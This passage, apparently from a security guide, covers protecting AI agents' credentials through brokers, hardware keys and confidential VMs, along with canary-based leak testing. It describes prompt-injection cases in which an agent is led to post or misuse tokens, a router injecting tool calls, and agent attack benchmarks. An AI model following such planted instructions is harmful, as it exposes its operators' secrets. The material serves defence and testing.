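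## Moving the decrypted credential into another process or a chip

Operators would have fewer leaked credentials to replace if the agent runtime never held any. A credential broker keeps the decrypted credential in its own memory instead of the runtime's. For some kinds of login, a security chip can keep the secret out of every program's memory.

### One request through a broker

Suppose the agent that lists GitHub issues has only a placeholder, such as `placeholder-github-7f3a`, and the real token is in a broker. A typical request goes like this:

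1. **Request.** The tool puts the placeholder where the token would normally go. In some designs the agent only names a stored connection, such as "github".
2. **Check the caller.** The broker confirms that this agent may use this credential.
3. **Check the destination.** The credential's record lists api.github.com as its only host. The broker rejects a request to any other host.
4. **Decrypt.** The broker decrypts the token and puts it in the header in place of the placeholder.
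5. **Forward.** The broker verifies GitHub's certificate and sends the request over its own TLS connection.
6. **Filter the reply.** If the token appears in the response, the broker removes it before passing the rest to the tool.
7. **Wipe and log.** The broker erases its copy and records the credential's name, the destination and the result.

OpenClaw has an optional proxy that works in much this way. It replaces a placeholder only in requests to the hosts bound to that credential. OpenClaw blocks any request containing a string that looks like a placeholder but that it does not recognize. The operator has to save the credential as a protected secret, because OpenClaw also has a kind of environment entry that agents can read. Someone who steals the placeholder cannot recover the credential from it outside OpenClaw's gateway process. The gateway still holds the real value, so this design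 protects better against prompt injection than against someone who reads the gateway's memory.

A broker should replace placeholders only in the header where the service expects the token. If it replaced them anywhere in a request, an attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent post a public GitHub issue containing the placeholder, and the broker would put the real token in the issue.

HTTPS complicates the design because an ordinary proxy can't read encrypted requests or add headers to them. The agent can instead call the broker directly. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare company's system in which each agent's container sends model requests to a local address, localhost:8443, where a second container adds the API key and forwards them to Anthropic. Alternatively, the operator can make the agent's software trust certificates that the broker issues, so that the broker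 can decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again. The operator must then also protect the key that signs those certificates.

### Forwarding the request or handing out a short-lived token

A broker can forward an agent's calls or give the agent a credential to use directly. In *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, Hartman (2026) compares three models. In the proxy model, the broker adds the credential and forwards the request. In the minting model, it uses a long-lived credential to obtain a short-lived one with narrow permissions for the agent to use. In the wrapping model, it gives the agent the long-lived credential and schedules its revocation. Hartman advises against wrapping for new systems, because the credential stays valid if revocation fails.

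Hartman recommends minting a token for the agent where the service supports it. The agent then contacts the service directly, so the broker does not slow down each call or become a single point of failure. Because this leaves a working token in the agent's memory, Hartman adds DPoP, a standard that ties a token to a private key. The agent uses the key to sign a proof for every request, so a stolen token is useless without it.

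Posta (2026), in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, argues that most companies should forward requests instead. DPoP works only if the issuer ties the token to a key and the service checks the proof on every request. GitHub's personal access tokens, ordinary API keys and most tokens for online business software lack that check. Posta's company sells a gateway that forwards requests, but the objection to DPoP is sound.

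Token lifetimes are another problem for minting. Hartman's example token lasts 60 seconds. If the example runtime used a new one for each of its 600 calls an hour, it would hold ten valid tokens on average. But the service sets the minimum lifetime. GitHub's tokens for installed apps normally last an hour, and the shortest temporary keys from AWS's AssumeRole function last 15 minutes. A broker can also combine the two models by minting a short-lived token and adding it to the request itself, so a token that leaks anyway is only usable for a short time.

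### How agentgateway obtains and stores tokens

agentgateway, the open-source gateway that Posta writes about, handles traffic between agents and tools. In the commercial version, the user first logs in through their company's identity provider, and the agent's software receives a token that identifies the user to the gateway. When the agent first needs GitHub, the gateway has no GitHub token for that user, so it returns an error with a web address where the user can approve access, much as in MCP's URL mode. The gateway stores the resulting tokens under the user's identity and adds one to each later request.

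The agent still holds the token from the identity provider, although Posta writes that nothing on the agent's side of the connection is worth stealing. Unless something else ties that token to the agent, anyone who steals it and can reach the gateway could make requests as the user until the token expires. The thief would not get the GitHub token, which is a real improvement, but could still use it through the gateway.

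The gateway's database now contains every user's tokens. agentgateway encrypts each entry with its own data key and the data keys with a wrapping key. The encryption also includes the owner and the service as associated data, so one user's ciphertext won't decrypt in another user's entry. If an attacker takes over the controller, which decrypts the tokens, the consequences depend on who can use the wrapping key, as Posta explains in the second part of the series.

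By default, the controller reads the wrapping key from a Kubernetes secret at startup. An attacker who copies the key and the database can decrypt everything later on another computer. Posta says nobody should use this setting in production.

The wrapping key can instead stay in AWS's key-management service, KMS, which decrypts data keys on request and logs each operation. A stolen database is then useless on its own, but an attacker who compromises the controller can still use KMS to decrypt every entry. At 100 requests a second, decrypting 5,000 credentials would take 50 seconds. The operator would see the requests in the log and could withdraw the controller's access, but probably not before the attacker had finished.

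In the strictest mode, the controller has no standing permission to decrypt. For each request, a separate service verifies the user's identity and a fresh proof from the gateway, then gives the controller brief permission to decrypt that user's credential. An attacker who compromises the controller can no longer read the whole database at will unless they also take over the permission service.

Even this mode does not protect tokens in use, because the controller still handles them in plaintext. The example runtime makes about 300 calls in half an hour, spread over 50 credentials. An attacker who watched its controller for that long would probably see all 50. The strict mode gives much better protection to credentials that users rarely need.

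### Sixteen tests of one vault

On September 27, 2026, Kenney and colleagues ran two experiments on Corvic Security Vault, their own company's product. The agent's code names a connection, and the vault adds the credential outside the code's sandbox. Each experiment ran Python code in the sandbox with access to one connection, first to FRED, an economic data service run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and then to GitHub.

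The researchers wrote down the expected result of each test beforehand. As a positive control, they queried GitHub for the logged-in user. GitHub returned an authenticated identity, although the code had supplied no credential. As negative controls, they sent requests to services that return whatever headers they receive and to OpenAI's API, which was not the configured destination in either experiment. The returned headers contained no credential, and OpenAI rejected the requests as unauthenticated.

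They also searched the sandbox and found no recognizable secret in its 20 environment variables and none of 12 common credential files. Two addresses where cloud machines can often obtain login tokens did not respond within six seconds. All 16 security tests passed.

The FRED connection failed because the vault was set to send the key in an Authorization header, but FRED expects it in the web address. FRED replied that the key was missing. Kenney and colleagues report this as a functional failure with no leak, but it also weakens the first experiment. Without a successful login, there is no evidence that the vault added the FRED key to any request, so the key's absence from the returned headers proves little. The GitHub experiment is better evidence because the login worked.

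The search for secrets could also have missed a FRED key in a variable with an ordinary name. It looked for common token prefixes and suspicious variable names, but a FRED key is 32 lowercase letters and digits with no prefix.

Kenney and colleagues call the study small and say it is not a certification. They did not test redirects, token refresh, attempts to change where a hostname leads, or a configured service that an attacker has taken over. They also did not verify how the vault encrypts stored credentials or separates customers. The results support only the conclusion that, in this configuration, the agent's code could use a GitHub credential without finding it in the places the researchers checked.

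### The broker's memory needs the same protection

The broker, like a runtime, should decrypt credentials only when needed, store them in an encrypted buffer pool between requests, and keep them out of swap, crash dumps and logs. Hartman requires the component that handles credentials to erase each one immediately after use, and also wants it to have no shell and only restricted network access. Hartman assigns approval decisions to a separate component that never receives a credential.

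A broker also puts many credentials in one place. Hartman's main example is LiteLLM, a program that routes requests to model providers and holds the keys for them. In March 2026, attackers modified LiteLLM packages to collect cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords and model API keys from machines running them. According to Hartman, the wider campaign took an estimated 300 GB or more of compressed credentials, affecting about 500,000 corporate identities. Giving each team or service its own broker would limit the damage from one compromise.

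If the broker also adds the key for the language model, it acts as a router, and an attacker inside it could do more than steal the key. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the agent can't tell whether a reply came from the model provider. The attacker could therefore insert a tool call, which a coding agent might run on the developer's machine.

### When a permitted service sends the credential back

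A destination check doesn't help if the permitted service returns the credential in its reply, a risk OpenClaw's documentation warns about. A debugging page might list the headers it received, or an error message might repeat the full web address, which for a service like FRED includes the key. Kenney and colleagues did not test this case, because their vault never sent a credential to the services that returned headers.

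The broker is well placed to filter replies because it has the exact values it sent. It can search for the token and for the complete header value, which catches a password that HTTP basic authentication has converted to Base64. It has to decompress the reply first and search the response headers as well as the body. If the service returns the token in some other encoding, the filter will probably miss it. Allowing only the paths the agent needs is a useful second measure because it can block a debugging page altogether.

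Exact matching also misses new tokens issued during a login exchange, so the broker should perform the exchange itself and store the tokens without passing the reply to the agent.

### Redirects and loose destination rules

A permitted service can also redirect a request to another address. If the broker follows the redirect automatically, its HTTP client may send the credential to the new host. Many clients drop the Authorization header when the host changes but keep headers with other names, such as `X-API-Key`. It is safer for the broker to remove any key from the new address and return the redirect to the agent. The agent can then make a new request, and the broker will check that request's destination like any other.

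Destination rules can also be too broad. A check that matches only the beginning of a hostname would accept `api.github.com.example.net`, which belongs to whoever controls example.net. A rule for `*.amazonaws.com` would cover servers that attackers can rent from AWS. The broker should compare the complete hostname, require HTTPS and verify the certificate. An attacker who points the hostname to their own server would then also need a valid certificate for it.

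### Two processes under the same user

A separate broker process adds little protection if it runs under the same account as the agent. Code running under that account can read the broker's files, and often its memory unless the broker has set PR_SET_DUMPABLE to zero. OpenClaw keeps protected secrets in a database file that only its own account can read. Its documentation notes that storing a credential this way does not stop an agent with direct command access from reading files, and that OpenClaw relies on the sandbox to prevent that.

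The broker therefore needs its own user account, container or machine, and the agent must not have administrator rights. The agent must also be unable to bypass the broker. If the agent can read the credential file or obtain cloud credentials from the machine, the broker protects only the requests that pass through it.

Even when a separate broker process holds the credential, any program that can reach the broker may be able to use the credential. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes running the process that holds an agent's keys outside the agent's account and having it accept requests only from programs it started. Ganesan acknowledges that some operating systems can't reliably establish whether a request comes from such a program.

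Some products also let plaintext cross the boundary. Janee divides its broker into an Authority, which stores the credentials on a trusted machine, and a Runner on the agent's machine. For command-line tools, the Authority sends the decrypted credential to the Runner, which puts it in the environment of the command it starts, although the company describes the Runner as holding no secrets. The Runner removes the credential from the output, so it should not reach the model, but another program under the same account could read it while the command runs, which may take up to 30 seconds in an example from the company.

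NVIDIA's OpenShell, a sandbox for agents, keeps the model's API key outside the sandbox. NVIDIA says it also puts environment variables into the sandbox for services such as GitHub and GitLab, so an operator should check whether those variables contain real tokens. Permit.io's gateway stores credentials in plaintext unless the operator turns on its encrypted vault, according to its documentation, *Credentials & Connections*.

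### Signing keys that never leave the chip

Some services use signatures instead of bearer tokens. At login, the service sends a random challenge, the client signs it with a private key, and the service checks the signature with the matching public key, which it has stored. The private key can stay in a security chip, which receives the challenge and returns only the signature. Apple's Secure Enclave and the TPM (Trusted Platform Module) in many PCs work this way. hardware-enclave uses them so that a thief with the program's memory, its disk or a copy of its key files can't recover the private key.

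Because the key never enters ordinary memory, there is nothing to wipe from the heap or exclude from a crash dump. A copied signature is of little use, since the next login has a different challenge. However, code running under the same account can request new signatures from the chip. On a Mac, the chip can require a fingerprint or passcode for each signature, but this doesn't suit an agent that works while its user is asleep.

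A cloud key-management service can also sign without releasing the private key. The program then needs a credential to use that service. On a cloud machine, this is usually a temporary credential held in the program's memory.

A bearer token can't stay inside a chip when it is used, because the service has to receive the token itself. The chip can encrypt a GitHub token for storage, but a program still has to decrypt it and put it in a request header. If the encryption key never leaves the chip, an attacker who steals a copy of the memory can't decrypt the stored credentials from that copy alone, but any token in use when the copy was made is exposed.

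An agent can push code to GitHub over SSH with a key in a chip, but it can't use the chip to list issues through GitHub's web API, which requires a token. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source tool servers in which 88% required credentials and 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, the standard system for delegated logins.

Ganesan's design would extend hardware-held keys to many more agent logins. Each agent would have a separate key for each service. The runtime, not the model, would supply the service's address, so a signature obtained through a fake site would not work on the real one. A person would sign a list of permitted actions with an expiry date, and could approve risky actions individually from a phone. The design falls back on a broker for services that accept only bearer tokens. Nobody has yet built a full implementation.

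### Encrypting a whole virtual machine

Confidential virtual machines protect memory from the computer that hosts them. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's software cannot read. The two main versions for servers are Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. If the host copies the memory to a file, the file contains ciphertext, which addresses the problem of sandbox snapshots. Programs inside the virtual machine read the memory unencrypted, so bearer tokens work normally. A code runner inside the virtual machine can also read unencrypted memory, so the encryption does not help against a malicious skill.

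Before giving credentials to such a machine, an operator can ask for attestation, a signed report of the software it started with. A key service can then release the credentials only if the report matches an approved version. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running model routers in attested hardware for this reason, and Ganesan's design uses the same check for agents in the cloud.

### Physical attacks in 2025 and 2026

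In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module. Two of them, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. WireTap recorded encrypted data on its way to memory. According to Intel, the same data at the same address always produced the same ciphertext, so the researchers could build a dictionary that matched ciphertext to plaintext. Battering RAM redirected memory accesses with an interposer that cost less than €50, according to KU Leuven.

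TEE.fail extended the recording method to DDR5, which current servers use. The researchers extracted private signing keys from the encryption library OpenSSL, even when they turned on an AMD feature that hides ciphertext from the host. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed how to tamper with DDR5 as well, using parts that cost $159. The interposer causes an error when the processor writes to memory, so the memory module discards the write. The interposer then blocks the error signal, and the processor later reads the old data as if it were current. The encryption does not prevent this because old ciphertext still decrypts correctly.

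On Intel TDX, the researchers discarded the writes that should have cleared a new page table, the structure that maps a virtual machine's addresses to physical memory. Data they had left there earlier became the page table, which gave them access to any physical address. They could then switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, with a 50% chance of success per attempt, and copy its memory in plaintext. That copy would include an agent's tokens and wrapping key. The attack worked in TDX's default mode but not in its stronger optional mode.

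Forged attestation worked in both modes, and it may matter more for credentials. The researchers started their own virtual machine and replaced its software record with a trusted machine's record. A key service that relied on the forged report could then send credentials straight to the attacker. The effect on AMD's system was more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

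AMD and Intel both consider these attacks outside what their products are meant to stop. After TEE.fail, AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, and Intel repeated its earlier position on physical attacks in *TEE.fail* (2025). Both companies gave the same reason when responding to DDRop. De Meulemeester and colleagues respond that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose technicians can open the server. Someone could also install an interposer during shipping. The researchers' objection is convincing for a customer who wants protection from the provider itself.

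### Attacks that need only software

Several attacks on AMD's system in 2026 needed no physical access. With StackWarp, a malicious host could recover a private key from a confidential virtual machine by corrupting a single signature. AMD released updates for most affected processors in 2025, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026). XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack that leaves memory protections uninitialized at startup, so the host can read and change a virtual machine's memory. *SKYFALL* describes how a host can extract data through traces in the processor's cache.

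Attestation has also had problems. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how to extract the secret behind the keys that sign attestation reports on the first AMD processors with SEV-SNP. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert a connection to a compromised machine while the client checked a genuine one. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the diversion, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

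A confidential virtual machine is still useful against a curious administrator who lacks these tools or someone who steals a snapshot. The operator should install processor and firmware updates promptly and release only short-lived credentials to the machine, since an attacker may forge an attestation report.

### Choosing where to keep the plaintext

Most services still require bearer tokens, so a broker running under a separate account is usually the best choice for an agent that runs shell commands or third-party add-ons. Operators can combine it with the other options, for example by running the broker in a confidential virtual machine and keeping its wrapping key in a chip or key-management service.

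| | Buffer pool in the runtime | Broker under a separate account | Signing key in a chip | Runtime in a confidential virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works with bearer tokens | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Crash dump of the runtime | May contain tokens in use | Normally contains only placeholders | Does not contain the private key | May contain tokens in use |
| Copy of the whole machine's memory, taken by the host | Reveals all credentials | Reveals the broker's credentials if it runs on that machine | Does not contain the private key | Contains ciphertext, unless the host can break the protection |
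| Malicious code inside the runtime | Can copy every credential | Can use credentials but normally cannot copy them | Can request signatures but cannot copy the key | Can copy every credential |
| Main cost | Native code and careful wiping | Another service to run and protect | Few services accept signatures | Special hardware and frequent updates |
| Best suited to | Trusted code and tokens with narrow permissions | Agents that run shell commands or add-ons | SSH and internal services | Agents on rented servers |

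## Testing whether secrets leak

Most of these protections can fail without anyone noticing. If a library update starts logging headers or a page lock hits its limit, the runtime's requests still succeed. To find such faults, an operator can give the runtime fake credentials, run it, and search everything it leaves behind for them.

### A different canary for each route

The Dragos test used canary credentials to trace prompts that had left the runtime, and the same method works inside one machine. The tester plants a different value in each place that supplies credentials: the secret store, a tool server's environment, a settings file, a helper program's output and the reply to a login exchange. If the settings-file canary turns up in a log, the tester knows to trace the path from that file to the log. Each run needs new values, because swap space may still hold the old ones.

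A canary should resemble the credential it replaces. A fake GitHub token should start with "ghp_" and have 40 characters, because filters look for that format and hardware-enclave handles secrets longer than 32 bytes differently. A fake database password should include a character such as "+", which changes when a program puts it in a web address.

GitHub will reject a fake token, so the test needs a small local HTTPS server that stands in for GitHub and accepts only the canary. The test can also make the server reject a call, redirect it or stop responding. As in *CredLeakBench*, all traffic can stay on the machine's loopback address.

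Tests can also replace the language model with a scripted provider, which returns prewritten replies. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) bases most tests on scripted providers. The runtime then makes the same tool calls on every run, and the scripted provider can save the exact prompts it receives.

Leak tests should use the real runtime. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, point out that most agent security tests use a simplified program written for the test, so they miss flaws in the real plugin loader or memory store. Niu and colleagues instead ran OpenClaw and two related platforms in containers, planted canary credentials, and ran 406 attack tasks. They searched nine output channels, including replies, outgoing messages, memory files and the gateway log. Depending on the platform and model,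 20% to 70% of the attacks succeeded. Malicious plugins, which run inside the gateway process, succeeded every time on platforms without extra protection, whichever model was in use.

### Running the test

A disposable virtual machine with no real credentials is the safest place for the test, because the tester will copy all of its memory.

1. **Normal calls.** Make about 20 calls, using every canary at least once.
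2. **Failed calls.** Have the stand-in service reject the login, return a server error and redirect a request. Programs often log more when something goes wrong.
3. **Timeouts.** Let one request run past its time limit and cancel another halfway through.
4. **Crash.** Abort the runtime while a request is in progress.
5. **Restart.** Start the runtime again, make one more call and repeat the search.

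A memory dump reveals a credential only if it is taken while the credential is readable. If that is 8% of the time, a tester would need 36 dumps at random times for a 95% chance of catching it. It is easier to have the stand-in service hold a request open, then take one dump during the request, another just after the reply, and a third after ten idle minutes. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the same effect in programs that decrypt their own code a page at a time. One snapshot captures only a small part of the code, but someone who reads the memory throughout a long run eventually recovers nearly all of it.

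### Collecting the evidence

The runtime's own dump settings can hide leaked secrets from a test. If the runtime has set PR_SET_DUMPABLE to zero, the tester needs administrator rights to attach a debugger. The usual Linux tool for dumping a running process is gcore, part of the debugger GDB. According to GNU's manual for GDB, gcore by default leaves out memory that the program has excluded from dumps. A canary that the runtime failed to wipe from a protected buffer would therefore be missing from the file. Turning on GDB's *dump-excluded-mappings* setting includes those pages, as does gcore's *-a* option, which Lopez (2017) added in *Enable the user to dump all memory regions*. Making both kinds of dump is worthwhile because the default one is closer to what a crash would save.

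To include memfd_secret pages, the tester can pause the virtual machine and save its memory from the host. Pausing also stops the memory from changing while it is being copied, a common problem with live machines. Rzepka, Mader and colleagues (2026) note in *I Guess it is Correct* that memory acquisition often produces inconsistent results. The search should run on the host, because running it inside the virtual machine would put the list of canaries in the saved image.

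Searching swap is useful only if the machine has swapped something out. The tester should fill the memory until Linux starts swapping, with zram and zswap turned off because they compress pages. The tester should also search crash reports, the system log, the runtime's logs and traces, its settings files and the saved prompts. The locations that Kenney and colleagues probed are also worth searching.

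### Searching for every form of a canary

Programs re-encode credentials as they pass them along, so the tester has to search for several forms of each canary. These are the forms of *heap+7Kq*, shortened here to fit:

| Form | What to search for |
|---|---|
| Plain | `heap+7Kq` |
| URL-encoded | `heap%2B7Kq` |
| UTF-16, common in Windows and .NET programs | The same characters with a zero byte after each |
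| Base64, starting at the first byte of a group of three | `aGVhcCs3S3` |
| Base64, starting at the second byte | `hlYXArN0tx` |
| Base64, starting at the third byte | `oZWFwKzdLc` |

The Base64 strings leave out characters at the edges that depend on the neighboring text. YARA-X, VirusTotal's tool for finding patterns in files, can generate most of these forms itself:

```
rule heap_canary {
    strings:
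        $plain = "heap+7Kq" ascii wide
        $base64 = "heap+7Kq" ascii wide base64
        $url = "heap%2B7Kq" ascii wide nocase
    condition:
        any of them
}
```

Here *wide* adds the zero bytes, and *nocase* also finds the lowercase *%2b* that some libraries write. The first two lines are both needed. According to VirusTotal's *Text patterns*, a pattern marked *base64* no longer matches the plain text, so the second line alone would miss every unencoded copy.

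### Controls

That mistake would produce a clean result. To catch it, the tester leaves some canaries unprotected, one in an ordinary string that the program never wipes, one in the log and one in a tool's output. If the search doesn't find each of them where it should be, the search is broken and its other results can't be trusted. Swap and crash reports need their own controls, because a search can work on a log file and fail on a disk device. The tester should also search for a canary that nobody planted. Any match for it means the test's own files have contaminated the evidence.

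The authenticated call must also succeed, since a runtime that never decrypts a credential can't leak it. The FRED test was weak for this reason, because its login failed. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, accounts for this in its scoring. In one task, the agent has to look up a service's error count with a tool that requests the computer's environment variables, which the query doesn't need. A run counts as compromised if a canary reaches the tool, even if the agent reports the right count. A run that neither leaks a canary nor finishes the task counts as incomplete and earns no credit. When testing a runtime, the stand-in service's log is good evidence that the call succeeded, because the service accepts only the canary.

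### An illustrative set of results

Suppose the example runtime is written in Python and the tester follows one GitHub canary through 20 calls. Two calls fail, one tool has a leftover debugging line, and one command downloads a repository using HTTP basic authentication. The numbers below are invented, and each row keeps the measures above it and adds one. The last count includes a repeated prompt only once.

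| Measure added | Copies in idle memory | Copies in crash dump | Copies in swap | Copies in logs, traces, prompts and settings | Likely causes of the remaining copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 12 | 3 | 6 | Startup snapshot, environment variable, header strings, error messages, debugging line, a saved command |
| Just-in-time decryption and a minimal environment | 7 | 10 | 2 | 6 | Header strings, error messages, debugging line, a saved command |
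| Swap and crash dumps turned off | 7 | No file | No swap | 6 | The same |
| Log filter and output scan | 7 | No file | No swap | 2 | In memory, header strings and unfiltered text; on disk, a Base64 copy in the log and a saved permission rule |
| Broker under a separate account | 0 in the runtime, 3 in the broker | No file | No swap | 0 | Buffers in the broker's HTTP library |

The log filter doesn't reduce the number of copies in memory, because the unfiltered text stays on the heap. Having no crash dump is a weaker result than having one without the token, because if someone later turns crash dumps back on to investigate a bug, they will contain the token again. One copy in a prompt is more serious than seven on the heap, because it has left the machine.

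### What the same method found in password managers

In 2019, the security company Independent Security Evaluators (ISE) published a study of this kind, *Password Managers*. It examined 1Password 4, 1Password 7, Dashlane, KeePass and LastPass on Windows 10 in three states: not running, unlocked and locked. All five protected their stored files well when not running, but ISE could extract secrets from every one after the user had locked it.

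1Password 7 did worse than the older 1Password 4. It decrypted every entry as soon as the user unlocked it, and locking it left the entries and the master password in memory. LastPass overwrote the master password with the phrase "lastpass rocks", but left another copy of the password in a text buffer, usually close to that phrase. Dashlane freed the memory that held its decrypted entries without wiping it, and ISE sometimes found the entries there more than 24 hours later. During the study, a hardware fault crashed the test computer, and the resulting Windows crash dump contained secrets from a locked 1Password 7.

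These versions are long out of date, but later tests found similar faults. In January 2024, *Keep your memory dump shut* tested 12 desktop password managers and 12 browser plugins in six situations, such as after unlocking, after locking and after adding a password. Only three desktop programs and two plugins showed no plaintext password in any situation. NordPass held 24 copies of a newly added password. No desktop program exposed a password after the researchers killed and restarted it, which supports restarting a credential broker regularly.

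In May 2026 the security researcher Tom Jøran Sønstebyseter Rønning showed that Microsoft's Edge browser decrypted all saved passwords at startup and kept them readable in memory, including those the user never needed. Sims's *Microsoft Edge stores all your saved passwords unencrypted in memory* reports that another researcher had described the behavior in 2022 and that Chrome decrypted passwords only when needed. Microsoft first told Rønning that the behavior was by design, but changed course later that month. Malwarebytes' *Microsoft is changing Edge's plaintext password behavior* (2026) reports that Edge would decrypt passwords on demand from version 148, and heise online's *Microsoft Edge* confirms that the update shipped.

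### How a clean result can mislead

According to NVD's *CVE-2023-32784*, an attacker could recover all but the first character of KeePass's master password from a memory dump, swap file or hibernation file in every 2.x version before 2.54. ISE had wrongly concluded that nobody could recover the password from the memory of version 2.40.

Help Net Security's *KeePass flaw allows retrieval of master password, PoC is public (CVE-2023-32784)* explains that each typed character left a separate string in memory, with dots in place of the earlier characters. Typing "Password" left "•a", "••s", "•••s" and so on, and a short program could put the letters back in order. A search for the whole password would have found nothing. Searching for the first 12 characters of a canary as well as the whole value finds many partial copies, but it would have missed these strings too.

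Other encodings can also hide a canary, especially if a prompt injector tells the model to disguise it. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) tested ways of detecting stolen credentials in model output. A plain text search scored 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Their tests were small and preliminary, but the weakness is expected because a text search finds only the strings it is given.

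A clean result also covers only the code that ran. Joshi recommends using a script to list every way an agent's turn can end, then writing a test for each. This catches exits that developers tend to forget, such as an error that breaks out of the main loop. Even then, the results may not hold for a different library version or operating system.

Searching the machine can't reveal copies held by the model provider, GitHub or a monitoring service. To detect leaks there, the operator needs canary credentials that raise an alarm when someone tries to use them, as in the Dragos test.

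### What to test in every build and what to audit

The tests with a scripted provider and a stand-in service can run automatically on every build. They should cover normal calls, failures and timeouts, then search the logs, traces, settings files and saved prompts. Any canary found there, other than the controls, should fail the build, as should a missing control or a failed login. The build can also check a process dump, but a Python runtime will rarely reach zero copies of the canary, so the developers should set a limit and investigate when the count rises.

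Such tests can find faults even in a program whose author knows what to look for. Joshi applied a 30-item checklist to Crewroom, Joshi's own agent program. Crewroom passed 11 items and failed 14, and five remained untested. One of the failed items was a requirement to hide stored logins from every tool.

Slower tests belong in a periodic audit, perhaps every three months and after any major change to the operating system, language version or HTTP library. The audit should cover swap under memory pressure, hibernation files, whole-machine images and the system's crash handler. It should also include attacks on the runtime with a real model. Each attack needs several attempts because models respond differently from one run to the next. The operator should also repeat these attacks whenever the model changes.

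## What attackers can still do, and how to limit the damage

Attackers can still steal or misuse credentials from a runtime that passes every leak test. The tests check for copies left behind, but code running inside the runtime can take a credential while it is in use. A flaw in a server can also expose its live memory to outsiders, and a model that follows planted instructions can misuse a credential without seeing it.

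### Code that runs as the same user

Code inside the process can read plaintext right after decryption or call the decryption function itself. The hardware-enclave threat model calls this "the universal limitation of user-mode security" and claims protection only against passive attackers, who steal a file or a copy of memory.

Just-in-time decryption barely slows an active attacker. If each decryption takes ten microseconds, malicious code can decrypt all 50 of the example runtime's credentials in half a millisecond. It can also wait for the runtime to decrypt them, since the runtime uses each credential about every five minutes.

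Access checks have the same weakness. svault-ai's background process checks the user ID of any program that connects to it, applies the operator's access rules, and can use a language model to judge whether the stated reason for wanting a secret is plausible. These checks are meant for agents that mostly cooperate. A hostile program running under the same account can bypass them by reading the process's memory, according to svault-ai's documentation.

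### Credential theft from build runners

GitHub Actions runs automated jobs when a project's code changes. The runner, the program that carries out a job, resembles an agent runtime because it holds secrets while it runs code written by strangers.

More than 23,000 repositories used tj-actions/changed-files, an add-on for these jobs, when attackers took it over in March 2025. According to OSV's *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* (2025), their code took secrets from the runner's memory and printed them in the job's log. Anyone could read the log if the repository was public. An alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), lists cloud access keys, GitHub tokens and private RSA keys among the exposed secrets. It warns that they may appear encoded twice in Base64, which a filter looking for exact values would miss.

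The attackers first targeted agentkit, a framework for AI agents from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, according to Unit 42's *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*. Less than two hours before the wider attack began, they obtained a GitHub token that could change agentkit's code, but they could not use Coinbase's secrets or publish packages.

Other attackers have since read runner memory too. In March 2026, a group tampered with Trivy, a security scanner maintained by Aqua Security. The company's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) explains that the malicious code ran before the normal scan, so the jobs seemed to work as usual. On machines hosted by GitHub, a job can become administrator without a password, and the malicious code did so before reading the runner's memory. Neither setting PR_SET_DUMPABLE to zero nor moving the secrets to another process on the same machine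 would have stopped it. Unit 42 found similar code in ChainDrop, a worm that spreads through npm packages, and Microsoft found it in malware that spread through packages published under Red Hat's name.

Attackers can do damage with a stolen token even if it is short-lived, as happened to TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. GitHub issued the project's publishing job a temporary identity token, which npm accepted as proof of who was publishing. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), attackers took this token from the runner's memory on May 11, 2026, and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes.

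### Flaws that expose a server's memory

Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL disclosed in 2014, let outsiders read up to 64 KB of a web server's memory with each request. They could repeat the request as often as they liked. The best prize was usually the server's RSA private key, which depends on two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*. Their product, *N*, is public, so finding one prime is enough:

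*q = N / p*

OpenSSL appeared to erase its temporary copies of these numbers, but Light Blue Touchpaper's *Heartbleed and RSA private keys* reports that *p* still leaked. Cloudflare, which runs web servers for other companies, also investigated why.

Cloudflare tried to steal a key from its own test server and found it difficult. It then set up a vulnerable public site as a challenge, and outsiders extracted the key. Cloudflare's *The Heartbleed Aftermath* explains that the test server had handled little traffic, and a busy server leaves more intermediate values on the heap. Someone who tests an agent runtime with only a few calls could underestimate the risk of a leak for the same reason.

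The content delivery company Akamai already kept its RSA keys in a protected area of memory, but that area held only three of an RSA private key's six important values. The other three, which speed up calculations, were in ordinary memory, and any one of them is enough to work out the rest, according to SecurityWeek. A buffer pool would therefore have hidden an RSA key from Heartbleed only if the program had also kept every value derived from the key in protected memory.

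A more recent flaw, CVE-2025-14847, affected the database MongoDB. According to MongoDB's description, quoted in Openwall (2025), an outsider could obtain uninitialized heap memory without logging in. A program has reserved this memory but not yet filled it, so it can still contain whatever was there before. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on December 29, 2025, ten days after the NVD record first appeared (NVD, *CVE-2025-14847*, 2025).

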